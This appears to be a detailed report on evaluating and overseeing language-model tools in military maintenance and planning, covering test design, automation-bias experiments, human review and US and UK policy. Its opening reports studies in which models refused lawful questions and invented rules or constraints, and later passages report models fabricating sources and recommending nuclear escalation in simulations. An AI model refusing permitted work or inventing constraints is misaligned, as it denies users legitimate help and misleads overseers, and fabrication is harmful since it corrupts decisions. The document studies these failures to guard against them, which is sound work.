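Johns and colleagues also found two failures that matter more for advice. Some models invented rules or constraints when asked to justify an action, though the study gives no count. Others refused lawful questions, at most nine of the 519 (1.7 percent) for any one model, and words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of the refusals. These rates are low, and they count any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, so they could include formatting errors. The cut-off briefs in MA-Bench, nine of 50 (18 percent) for Claude Fable 5.1, suggest that models can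 do worse on longer and more realistic tasks.

The Army's doctrine writers now use AI tools for research and editing. One of them told Task & Purpose, for *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, that the most common hallucination they see is an invented source, such as a nonexistent 1994 *Military Review* article by a Colonel Jones. A program can catch this kind of error by looking up each citation in the library, but a person has to read the passage to tell whether a real source supports the claim.

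### The escalation studies

The best-known warnings about military advice from language models come from simulated crises between countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of eight fictional nations, with one model running all eight in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

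Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that the one that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, was also the only one whose developer had not trained it on human feedback. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with a small open model and found that simple changes reduced escalation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. An instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 percent. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so these changes may have made the advice worse in other respects.

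Newer models still raise concern. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises in which models were often willing to use tactical nuclear weapons but rarely went as far as all-out nuclear war. They never made even a symbolic concession when losing.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for a recommendation in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and repeating each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and most of these recommendations were for threats. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts.

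*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to say whether to launch a strike when asked directly, but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a game.

A battalion will not ask a chatbot about nuclear strikes, and none of these scenarios has a correct answer to score against. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the differences between countries may be sensible. The instability does carry over to tactical advice, where a recommendation that changes when someone repeats the question is a poor basis for a decision.

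### Writing the checklist

The worst credible result of bad tactical advice is death, often with no later check to catch the error and no way to undo the harm, so this use is class 4. Suppose the fictional battalion has to secure a bridge so that a relief convoy can cross by 0600. The packet contains the order, the rules on the use of force, a weather forecast and two reports about the bridge. An engineer rated it for 60 tons yesterday, and a drone crew reported possible damage this morning, which nobody has confirmed. The convoy could use a ford instead, but would need three hours to get there and cross.

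Two planners write the checklist separately, as the mechanics did for the summary test.

| Item | Basis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The convoy has to cross by 0600 | Stated in the order | 9 |
| No firing within 500 meters of the hospital by the bridge | Stated in the rules | 9 |
| Someone has to inspect the bridge before the convoy leaves | Two reports that conflict | 5 |
| The commander has to choose between bridge and ford by 0300 | Inferred from the travel time | 5 |
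| Another unit controls the road to the north | Stated in the order | 2 |
| The draft presents the drone crew's report as confirmed | Wrong move | −5 |
| The draft plans fire into the area around the hospital | Wrong move | −9 |

Draft A leaves out the inspection, the 0300 decision and the other unit, but recommends no wrong action. It scores 18/30, or 0.60, by the MA-Bench formula. Draft B meets every requirement, including a sentence about the hospital, but its fire plan still covers the hospital. Draft B scores higher, at (30 − 9)/30, or 0.70, even though its plan could kill patients.

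The battalion should therefore keep the counts separate when deciding on approval. It can report the omission rate for each type of item (stated, combined and inferred) and treat any wrong move worth 9 as a failure of the whole draft. Someone still has to compare each draft with the packet to find fabrications. The independent program from the logistics test can check the draft's fuel, distances and timings.

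### Altered and contradictory reports

Next, testers change the packet, as they changed the inputs to the fuel plan. This quickly finds faults like the cloud error in DASH-2. If the forecast changes from clear to overcast and the recommended weapon stays the same, the tool is probably not using the forecast.

| Change to the packet | The draft passes if |
|---|---|
| The bridge's rating falls to 20 tons, and the convoy has 30-ton trucks | It sends the heavy trucks to the ford |
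| A later order moves the crossing to 0500 | It uses 0500 and moves the ford decision to 0200 |
| A second engineer contradicts the first | It gives both ratings, with their times, and asks for an inspection |
| The rules on the use of force are missing | It lists them as missing and invents none |
| The documents come in a different order, or the units have other names | The main recommendation stays the same |

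Each version needs at least five runs, as in the summary test. The wording will vary from run to run even when the drafts are sound, so testers should compare the recommendation and the key facts. A low temperature setting will make the runs more alike, but a tool can still give the same wrong answer every time.

Testers should record refusals and unfinished drafts as separate types of failure. A program can check that every required heading is present and that the last section ends properly. The battalion should also test lawful requests in the plain language soldiers use, including words that might trigger a filter.

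### The human baseline and the grading

Without a human comparison, the battalion cannot tell whether an omission rate of 40 percent is poor or normal. Staff teams who have not seen the checklist should write briefs from the same packets. The battalion's packets are much shorter than those in MA-Bench, so this might take an afternoon rather than a week. A clerk then puts all the briefs into one format so graders cannot tell which came from the tool.

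DASH-3 compared software with people working under pressure on unfamiliar problems, which is realistic for some situations and unfair for others. The battalion can run half its teams against the clock and give the rest ample time. In the first DASH experiment, as ExecutiveGov describes it, battle managers worked through a scenario on their own and then a similar one with the tools, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. To account for this, half the teams should start with the tool.

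The most useful result may be the overlap between what the staff misses and what the tool misses. Suppose a checklist has 40 requirements. The staff misses 12 and the tool misses 16, but they both miss only six. Together they cover 34, compared with 28 for the staff alone. A tool that is worse than the staff overall can still be useful as a second reader, if the staff writes its own analysis first and does not replace it with the tool's draft. How officers respond to such advice is a question for the design of the review.

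A second language model can do some of the grading. The MA-Bench results support using one to find omissions, once its grades have been checked against those of the unit's own planners. It should give a verdict on every item, not only the failures, and quote the draft each time. People should grade the wrong moves, where the MA-Bench grader disagreed most with planners. The grading model should also come from a different developer than the tool, because this is an easy way to avoid the bias that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured, though that bias was very small, at most 0.03.

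The number of scenarios limits what these tests can show, because items from the same packet are not independent. Forty scenarios would halve the margin in MA-Bench to about 0.04. But even if the tool made no critical wrong moves in those 40, its true rate of such moves could be as high as 7 percent, and few units could write the 299 scenarios needed to rule out a rate of 1 percent. For now, a tool that passes can suggest points the staff may have missed, but the staff still has to do its own mission analysis.

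## Designing a human review that catches errors

Even a tool that passes its tests will make some serious errors. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it. The Army credits such checks for the accuracy of its AIAM tool, but its articles contain no information on how often the checks find an error.

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how well people check automated aids. Complacency means checking an aid too little because it is usually right, and automation bias means giving its output more weight than the evidence warrants. People also sometimes reject an aid's correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A review has to guard against both over-reliance and aversion, since a supervisor who ignores the tool gets no benefit from it.

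### Counting the errors that escape

The escape rate is the share of outputs whose serious errors pass the reviewer and reach a decision:

escape rate = share of outputs with a serious error × (1 − share of those errors that the reviewer catches)

Suppose the fictional battalion's tool writes a daily summary for each of 200 vehicles, or 10,000 summaries in 50 working days. The developer then replaces the tool with a better one.

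| | Old tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Summaries with a serious error | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 160 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| Errors that escape | 40 | 30 |

The better tool makes a quarter as many serious errors, but the number that get past reviewers falls only from 40 to 30. If the reviewers' catch rate had dropped below 20 percent, more would have got through than with the old tool. Reviewers now find an error in one summary in 500, down from about one in 60.

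The drop from 80 to 40 percent is invented, but there is evidence that people miss rare things more often. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in 100 did. Reading work orders is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ.

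Most alarms are also false when errors are rare. If the reviewers wrongly flag 3 percent of the better tool's 9,950 sound summaries, they raise about 300 false alarms while catching 20 real errors. Each false alarm takes only a few minutes of reading, but after several weeks a reviewer may well stop raising alarms.

### Why people miss what an aid misses

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments on automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight trials of about eight minutes in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that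 announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of them. Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it is an omission error by the user. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions even though the gauges or the map contradicted them, which is a commission error by the user.

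Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. They didn't think it was perfect, and on average guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. So a warning that a tool can be wrong is probably not enough to make people check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges tended to make the most errors.

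Experienced pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards, the pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. A maintenance supervisor who reads summaries between phone calls faces a similar risk.

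A common measure in medicine is how often a doctor gives up a right answer because of a wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 6 to 11 percent from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The rate was about 7 percent, although the AI improved the experts' performance overall.

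Another experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Neither experiment used a language model, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used one showed automation bias when it was wrong.

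### Experiments with soldiers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet gave an answer, usually received advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education from a nine-country survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

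The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials with AI advice (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). These trials include those in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this error, so the percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model gives rates about twice as high, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

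The choice of denominator is a bigger problem for algorithm aversion, reported as 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. About half of the advice was right, so if all 229 cases counted among cadets were real rejections, they would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes cadets who had no reason to change their answer because it was already right. The study's conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice is therefore weakly supported.

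The cadets always saw the advice before they could revise an answer, so the study could not measure users' omission errors. The two groups also differed in skill, though the statistical model adjusts for this. In practice rounds, the public identified 52 percent of aircraft correctly, about the same as guessing, while the cadets identified 77 percent. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

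*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports algorithm aversion instead. Two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians were at risk. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail.

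Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study. Approval rates also don't show whether anyone caught an error, because the rate falls both when a participant spots a bad recommendation and when a participant rejects a sound one out of distrust.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched short films through a simulated weapon sight and were asked whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those that image-recognition software adds, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to their answers, though a study of this size could miss a modest one.

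### Why targeting says little about paperwork

These results are easier to reconcile given what people could check for themselves and how much attention they had to spare. The Australian cadets could see whether a man was holding a rifle or a camera, and had nothing else to do. The simulator students had accurate gauges but were busy with the joystick. Mammograms are harder to read than a photograph of an aircraft, so a wrong suggestion influences the answer more.

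The Australian cadets and the simulator students both knew that the aid could be wrong, so warnings don't explain the difference, but experience with an accurate aid might. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while a supervisor may see hundreds. None of these experiments followed anyone through months of use.

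The stakes are also more obvious in a targeting decision. People hesitate to approve a strike that might hit civilians, and refusing takes no further work. Releasing a truck whose summary lists no faults is the easy choice, and nothing on the screen suggests that doing so could kill someone. This is an inference rather than a finding, but it is a reason not to treat caution in a strike experiment as evidence that clerks will be careful with work orders.

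In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts did a task closer to paperwork, marking medical terms in clinical notes. Some of the experts had suggestions from a model. They marked a median of 31 percent of the compound terms that took some initiative to find, compared with 64 percent for those without suggestions. Everyone without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the heart, but only 46 percent of those with suggestions did. The experts with suggestions still believed they had been more thorough. A supervisor's impression of having checked carefully is therefore poor evidence that the review works.

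*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with one figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen.

| Planted error | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
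| Digits mixed up | 82% |
| Right number, wrong year or category | 77% |
| Number that breaks one of the rules | 31% |

Workers caught copying errors fairly well but errors of interpretation poorly. In a maintenance summary, a wrong part number is a copying error. Reviewers need the most help checking interpretations that depend on a rule, such as whether a truck with a "deferred" steering fault can be driven.

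### Changing what the reviewer sees and does

One remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the model's output. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It may not be enough on its own, since the pathology experts had judged every image two weeks earlier and still adopted some wrong estimates.

For numbers, a unit can measure how much reviewers defer to the tool. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard formula:

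weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a planner first estimates 5,000 gallons, the tool suggests 6,000 and the planner settles on 5,800, the weight given to the advice is 800/1,000, or 0.8. A planner whose average weight is 0.8 both when the tool is right and when it is wrong is not checking the advice. The weight is undefined when the first estimate already matches the advice.

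A supervisor who reads a truck's whole history and makes a judgment before seeing the model's summary spends extra time and hardly needs the summary. A quicker method is to show the supervisor the database's list of open work orders for brakes, steering, wheels and engine. The supervisor marks any that should keep the truck parked, and only then sees the summary.

Linking each statement to its source line helps reviewers catch alterations and fabrications. Liu and Gao cite a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. But links cannot reveal a fault that the summary omits, so the screen should also show the work orders beside the summary and highlight every open one that the summary does not mention.

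Flagging an error should take one click. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These workers caught fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In a class 4 use, a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, so the supervisor should only have to flag the problem, and a clerk can correct it.

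### Choosing and training reviewers

Adding a second reviewer may not help much. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs, and the pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as those who flew alone. The second student also had arithmetic to do, much as a second reviewer in a busy office would probably have other work.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. In the illustrative example, 30 of the better tool's 50 serious errors get past one reviewer. If a second reviewer independently catches 40 percent of those, 18 get past both. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors and catches only 10 percent, 27 get past both. The second reviewer should therefore work from the records without seeing the first one's verdict. Each reviewer should also know which decision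 they are responsible for. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which responsibility for performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a small bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference.

Training has some effect, but it depends on the content. Skitka gave the students one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
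|---|---|
| Told that they could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify them | 3.31 |
| Told about both types of user error and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the others. The word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and none of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Teaching supervisors about automation bias is worth an hour, but it will probably not help them notice a fault that the summary leaves out. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that training and changes to procedure do not address all the causes of apparent over-reliance.

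A little general knowledge of AI may do harm. Among Horowitz and Kahn's 9,000 adults, people with the least knowledge were slightly averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge relied on them too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The study compared different people at one moment, so it does not prove that a short course makes anyone overconfident. A briefing should cover the tool's measured errors as well as how to use it. The West Point cadets paid attention to such information, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way.

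In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A unit could reasonably choose a skeptical mechanic as its reviewer.

Skepticism of a model's advice can reduce accuracy if it becomes a matter of reputation. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants received advice that they knew was 85 percent accurate, while their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time. Concern about their image led them to follow the advice less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. Commanders should therefore avoid treating use of the tool as laziness or as a test of loyalty.

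### Time and workload

Workers who spent longer on Beck and colleagues' task missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. Time pressure did not make the pathologists abandon right answers for wrong AI estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues note that other experiments give conflicting results on whether people rely on an aid more or less when short of time.

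A unit can work out whether its supervisors have enough time for a review. If the battalion's supervisors have two hours a day for 200 summaries, they can spend 36 seconds on each. If they review only the 30 vehicles due to leave the next day, they have four minutes for each. A supervisor who has to release 60 vehicles before an exercise needs either more people or permission to release them late. Without a limit on how many vehicles they review in the time available, supervisors will shorten each review to fit.

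### Seeded errors

Seeded errors are errors that a unit plants to test whether reviewers find them. They also make errors more common, which should help reviewers stay alert if Wolfe and colleagues' result carries over. Airport X-ray systems similarly insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags.

Suppose a program alters one of the 30 summaries each day, for instance by deleting an open brake fault. If the supervisors catch 40 of the 50 altered summaries over 50 days, their catch rate is 80 percent, with a plausible range of about 66 to 90 percent. That is precise enough to tell a good review from a poor one, but not to compare two similar supervisors.

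The errors planted to test supervisors have to resemble the tool's real errors. Suppose 70 percent of its serious errors are omissions and 30 percent are changed numbers. If supervisors catch 40 percent of the omissions and 80 percent of the changed numbers, the true catch rate is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80, or 52 percent. If all the planted errors are changed numbers, the unit will measure a catch rate of 80 percent and expect supervisors to miss 10 of 50 serious errors, when they will miss 24.

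To keep seeded errors from affecting real decisions, the program must keep the true summary, restore it as soon as the supervisor decides, and show the supervisor what they missed. Until the unit has tested this step, it should seed errors only in old records. Supervisors should know that seeded errors exist, but not when they will appear. If supervisors don't know about them, the first one they find may convince them that the tool is less reliable than it is.

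### Using a second model as a checker

A second language model can read every summary without tiring, but it may defer to a tool much as people do. Liu and Gao tested 11 model configurations from four companies in 16,572 audits, asking whether short pieces of computer code had a security flaw. Some prompts included notes from a code-analysis program, and the researchers made some of these notes false.

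False reassurance did the most damage. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. This difference would matter in maintenance records, where the dangerous statements are reassuring ones such as "part fitted" and "no open faults".

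Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best wording raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code but failed on new code. Verifying each note against the code in a separate request and then showing the model which notes were wrong worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false reassurance. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

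Code is easier to check than a truck, and the study did not test models that check other models' summaries, but its results still suggest some simple precautions. The checker should not see any statement by the first model that it has verified its own work. For each fault the summary lists as closed, a separate request should give the checker the original work orders and ask whether a signed repair entry exists. Where a database field holds the answer, an ordinary program should do the comparison, since claims that the work was verified would not affect its result.

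If supervisors see the checker's alarms first, they may come to assume that no alarm means no fault, as the simulator students did with their aid. It is safer for supervisors to review the summary and record a decision before any alarms appear. They can then change the decision, and the log keeps both versions so the unit can see which faults the supervisor caught alone and which the checker helped catch.

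### Matching the review to the use

For summaries of open faults, reviewers can complete these steps in the four minutes per vehicle only if the software prepares the screen. Other uses need a different first judgment and a different kind of check.

| Use | Before seeing the output, the reviewer | Afterwards, the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of open faults | Marks the faults that should keep the vehicle parked | Open work orders that the summary does not mention |
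| Answer from a manual | Writes down the vehicle's model and the task | The manual's own page, including any warnings before the step |
| Fuel plan | Makes a rough estimate of gallons and tankers | The source, unit and date of each input |
| Tactical advice | Writes a mission analysis with the staff | What each option takes for granted |
| List of parts on order (class 1) | Does nothing | A random sample, perhaps one list in 20 |

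A reviewer who has just made the rough fuel estimate would notice a unit error at once, because 1,522 gallons is far too low for a move that needs nearly 6,000. The estimate would probably not reveal a missing 20 percent reserve, so the unit depends on the independent program to catch that error.

Tactical advice is the hardest to review, because the faults in the DASH-2 options were subtle and noticing them took knowledge of the weapons. A staff can ask the tool to list each option's assumptions, such as clear skies or an open road, and give each one to the officer who knows that subject. The tool may omit an assumption, so the officers should write their own lists before reading the tool's.

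## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a tool

A supervisor can reject a bad summary, but someone more senior has to decide whether the unit may use the tool and when it has to stop. US rules give that person broad duties but little detail, mainly because the Pentagon's test manual for AI does not yet cover language models.

### The rules in December 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which means trials in realistic conditions. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes generative AI, including language models, until methods for testing it mature, but the manual's requirements would suit a maintenance tool. Testers must keep a set of cases that the developers never see, allow for faulty inputs, and evaluate the model together with its users and the software around it. They must also keep testing as the model changes and after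 the system enters service.

The Pentagon also offers softer guidance. Its AI office published a toolkit for generative AI in December 2024, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports the trials a program runs during development. The department acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that its assessment methods and tools are "still emerging".

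The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, imposed broader duties on defense and intelligence agencies. They must adopt AI faster and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum requires testing but sets no pass mark. Agencies must also ensure that no vendor can disable a system, degrade it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials had 90 days to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. Some of those methods may be classified, so an approving officer should ask for the current text rather than rely only on what is public.

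Congress also included nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, many of which promote adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Section 1533, the most relevant here, creates a team to write a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements for AI models (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Section 1512 requires a security policy that addresses risks such as data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data.

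The act also sets up a pilot program for commercial AI in ground-vehicle maintenance. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the service in charge must assess feasibility, effectiveness, cost savings and cybersecurity and report to Congress, and authority for the program ends by 1 January 2029. A service could meet these assessment requirements without counting wrong repair entries, unless it interprets "effectiveness" to include errors.

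The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would also require records of how weapons and related AI systems select targets, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include such guardrails, so a unit should treat them as proposals until they become law.

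The UK's main text is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It covers AI across defense, not only in weapons, and applies the ministry's five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It gives named senior officers responsibility for AI in their organizations. Like the American texts, it leaves the people who approve a tool to set its acceptable error rate.

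### Why the weapons directive does not reach these tools

The best-known US policy on military AI is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in 2023. It governs weapons that select and engage targets on their own, and semi-autonomous weapons that engage targets an operator has chosen. It does not cover a tool that ranks courses of action, however much the tool's output influences an order, because the tool does not engage targets and a person gives the order.

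Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this a critical gap. They argue that these systems narrow the options before a human sees them, and that time pressure makes their recommendations hard to verify. They want the directive to require a named accountable person for each engagement involving AI-generated targets, logs that investigators can audit, and a legal review of the tool as a means of warfare. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors a more modest update. The White House ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, but the deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published update.

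*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) is closer to a defense of current policy. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to control every step. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that adding a human operator does not by itself make a system safe, and that armed forces should rely on testing, doctrine and training, over which they have unusual control.

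The experiments on automation bias support Kahn on that point. But the argument depends on testing, and the Pentagon's operational test manual exempts the systems in question. Kahn's argument therefore supports filling the testing gap rather than leaving things as they are. Extending the directive as critics propose would not fill the gap for most of the uses discussed here, because their proposals concern targeting and lethal force. A summary that hides a steering fault, for example, would remain outside the directive.

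### The argument for fielding fast

The White House blames earlier "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI while competitors kept building their own. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told DefenseScoop that the Army should give soldiers a restricted, monitored "safe playground", let them build things and accept some mistakes. The 82nd Airborne's maintenance officer, who built the readiness tools there, had never used the platform before 2025. A year-long approval process would probably have stopped that work. Garciga also says technical guardrails usually catch people who try something a platform isn't ready for.

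Early use can also find faults quickly, but it leads to a better tool only when someone has budgeted for repairs. Staff at the US Army War College used Donovan, a commercial planning assistant, in a week-long war game in May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that it guessed movement times instead of calculating them and could not reason about geography. The contract did not pay the vendor to fix these problems, so the tool did not improve.

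Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the old barriers needed removing. They object that the Pentagon required adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release without adding evaluators to match, and that the June memorandum did not name an office responsible for assurance or fund the work. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut the operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which models fabricated answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those 2025 results are a poor guide to a current tool that answers from documents, but the argument about the shortage of evaluators does not depend on them.

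Sorting uses by consequence class settles much of this dispute, because some uses suit quick adoption and others need caution. A unit can start using the tool's parts lists (class 1) tomorrow and check a random sample. It should not use the tool's summaries to release trucks (class 4) until the tool has passed its tests, however new the model is.

### Requirements for each use

In the table, "rule" means that an existing regulation or policy requires the step, "practice" means that maintenance units or staffs already do it, and "proposal" means that no official text supports it. The table assumes that each use is class 4.

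| Use | Evidence before fielding | Live checks | Who signs | What the unit logs | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a manual passage | 299 questions of each type, some with the page removed (proposal) | Mechanic works from the manual's own page (rule) | Mechanic who does the repair (practice) | Question, passages found, manual edition (proposal) | Eight serious errors in 300 audited answers (proposal) |
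| Summarizing a record | Audit of the records, then 299 histories for each serious failure (proposal) | Program finds open work orders that the summary lacks (proposal) | Supervisor who releases the vehicle (practice) | Work orders read, summary, supervisor's first judgment (proposal) | Eight serious errors in 300 audited summaries (proposal) |
| Drafting an entry | 299 drafts compared with the work done, including unfinished jobs (proposal) | Supervisor inspects the repair itself (practice) | Mechanic, then supervisor (practice) | Draft, final text, who changed it (proposal) | Eight in 300, or one signed entry for work nobody did (proposal) |
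| Drafting a plan | 299 plans that match an independent program (proposal) | Program recalculates every plan (proposal) | Officer who would sign it without the tool (practice) | Each input with its source and time (proposal) | One wrong plan gets past the program and the officer (proposal) |
| Advising on tactics | Comparison with staff teams on the same packets (proposal) | Staff writes its own analysis first (proposal) | Commander (rule) | Packet, advice, decision (proposal) | One critical wrong move reaches an order (proposal) |

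All the evidence requirements in the table are proposals, because no official test standard for language models sets them. The number 299 comes from the sample-size calculation for ruling out a 1 percent failure rate. Testing that many tactical scenarios would not be feasible, so the requirement in the last row is a comparison with human staffs.

Two of the live checks already exist, but people can use a tool as an excuse to skip them. Army maintenance regulations make the technical manual the standard for a repair, so a model's paraphrase of it has no authority. Supervisors inspect finished repairs because a well-written entry can record a part that was never installed. The other checks are new because they are for errors that are hard to notice in a fluent draft. A program can find some of these, such as a missing work order or a wrong total, in seconds.

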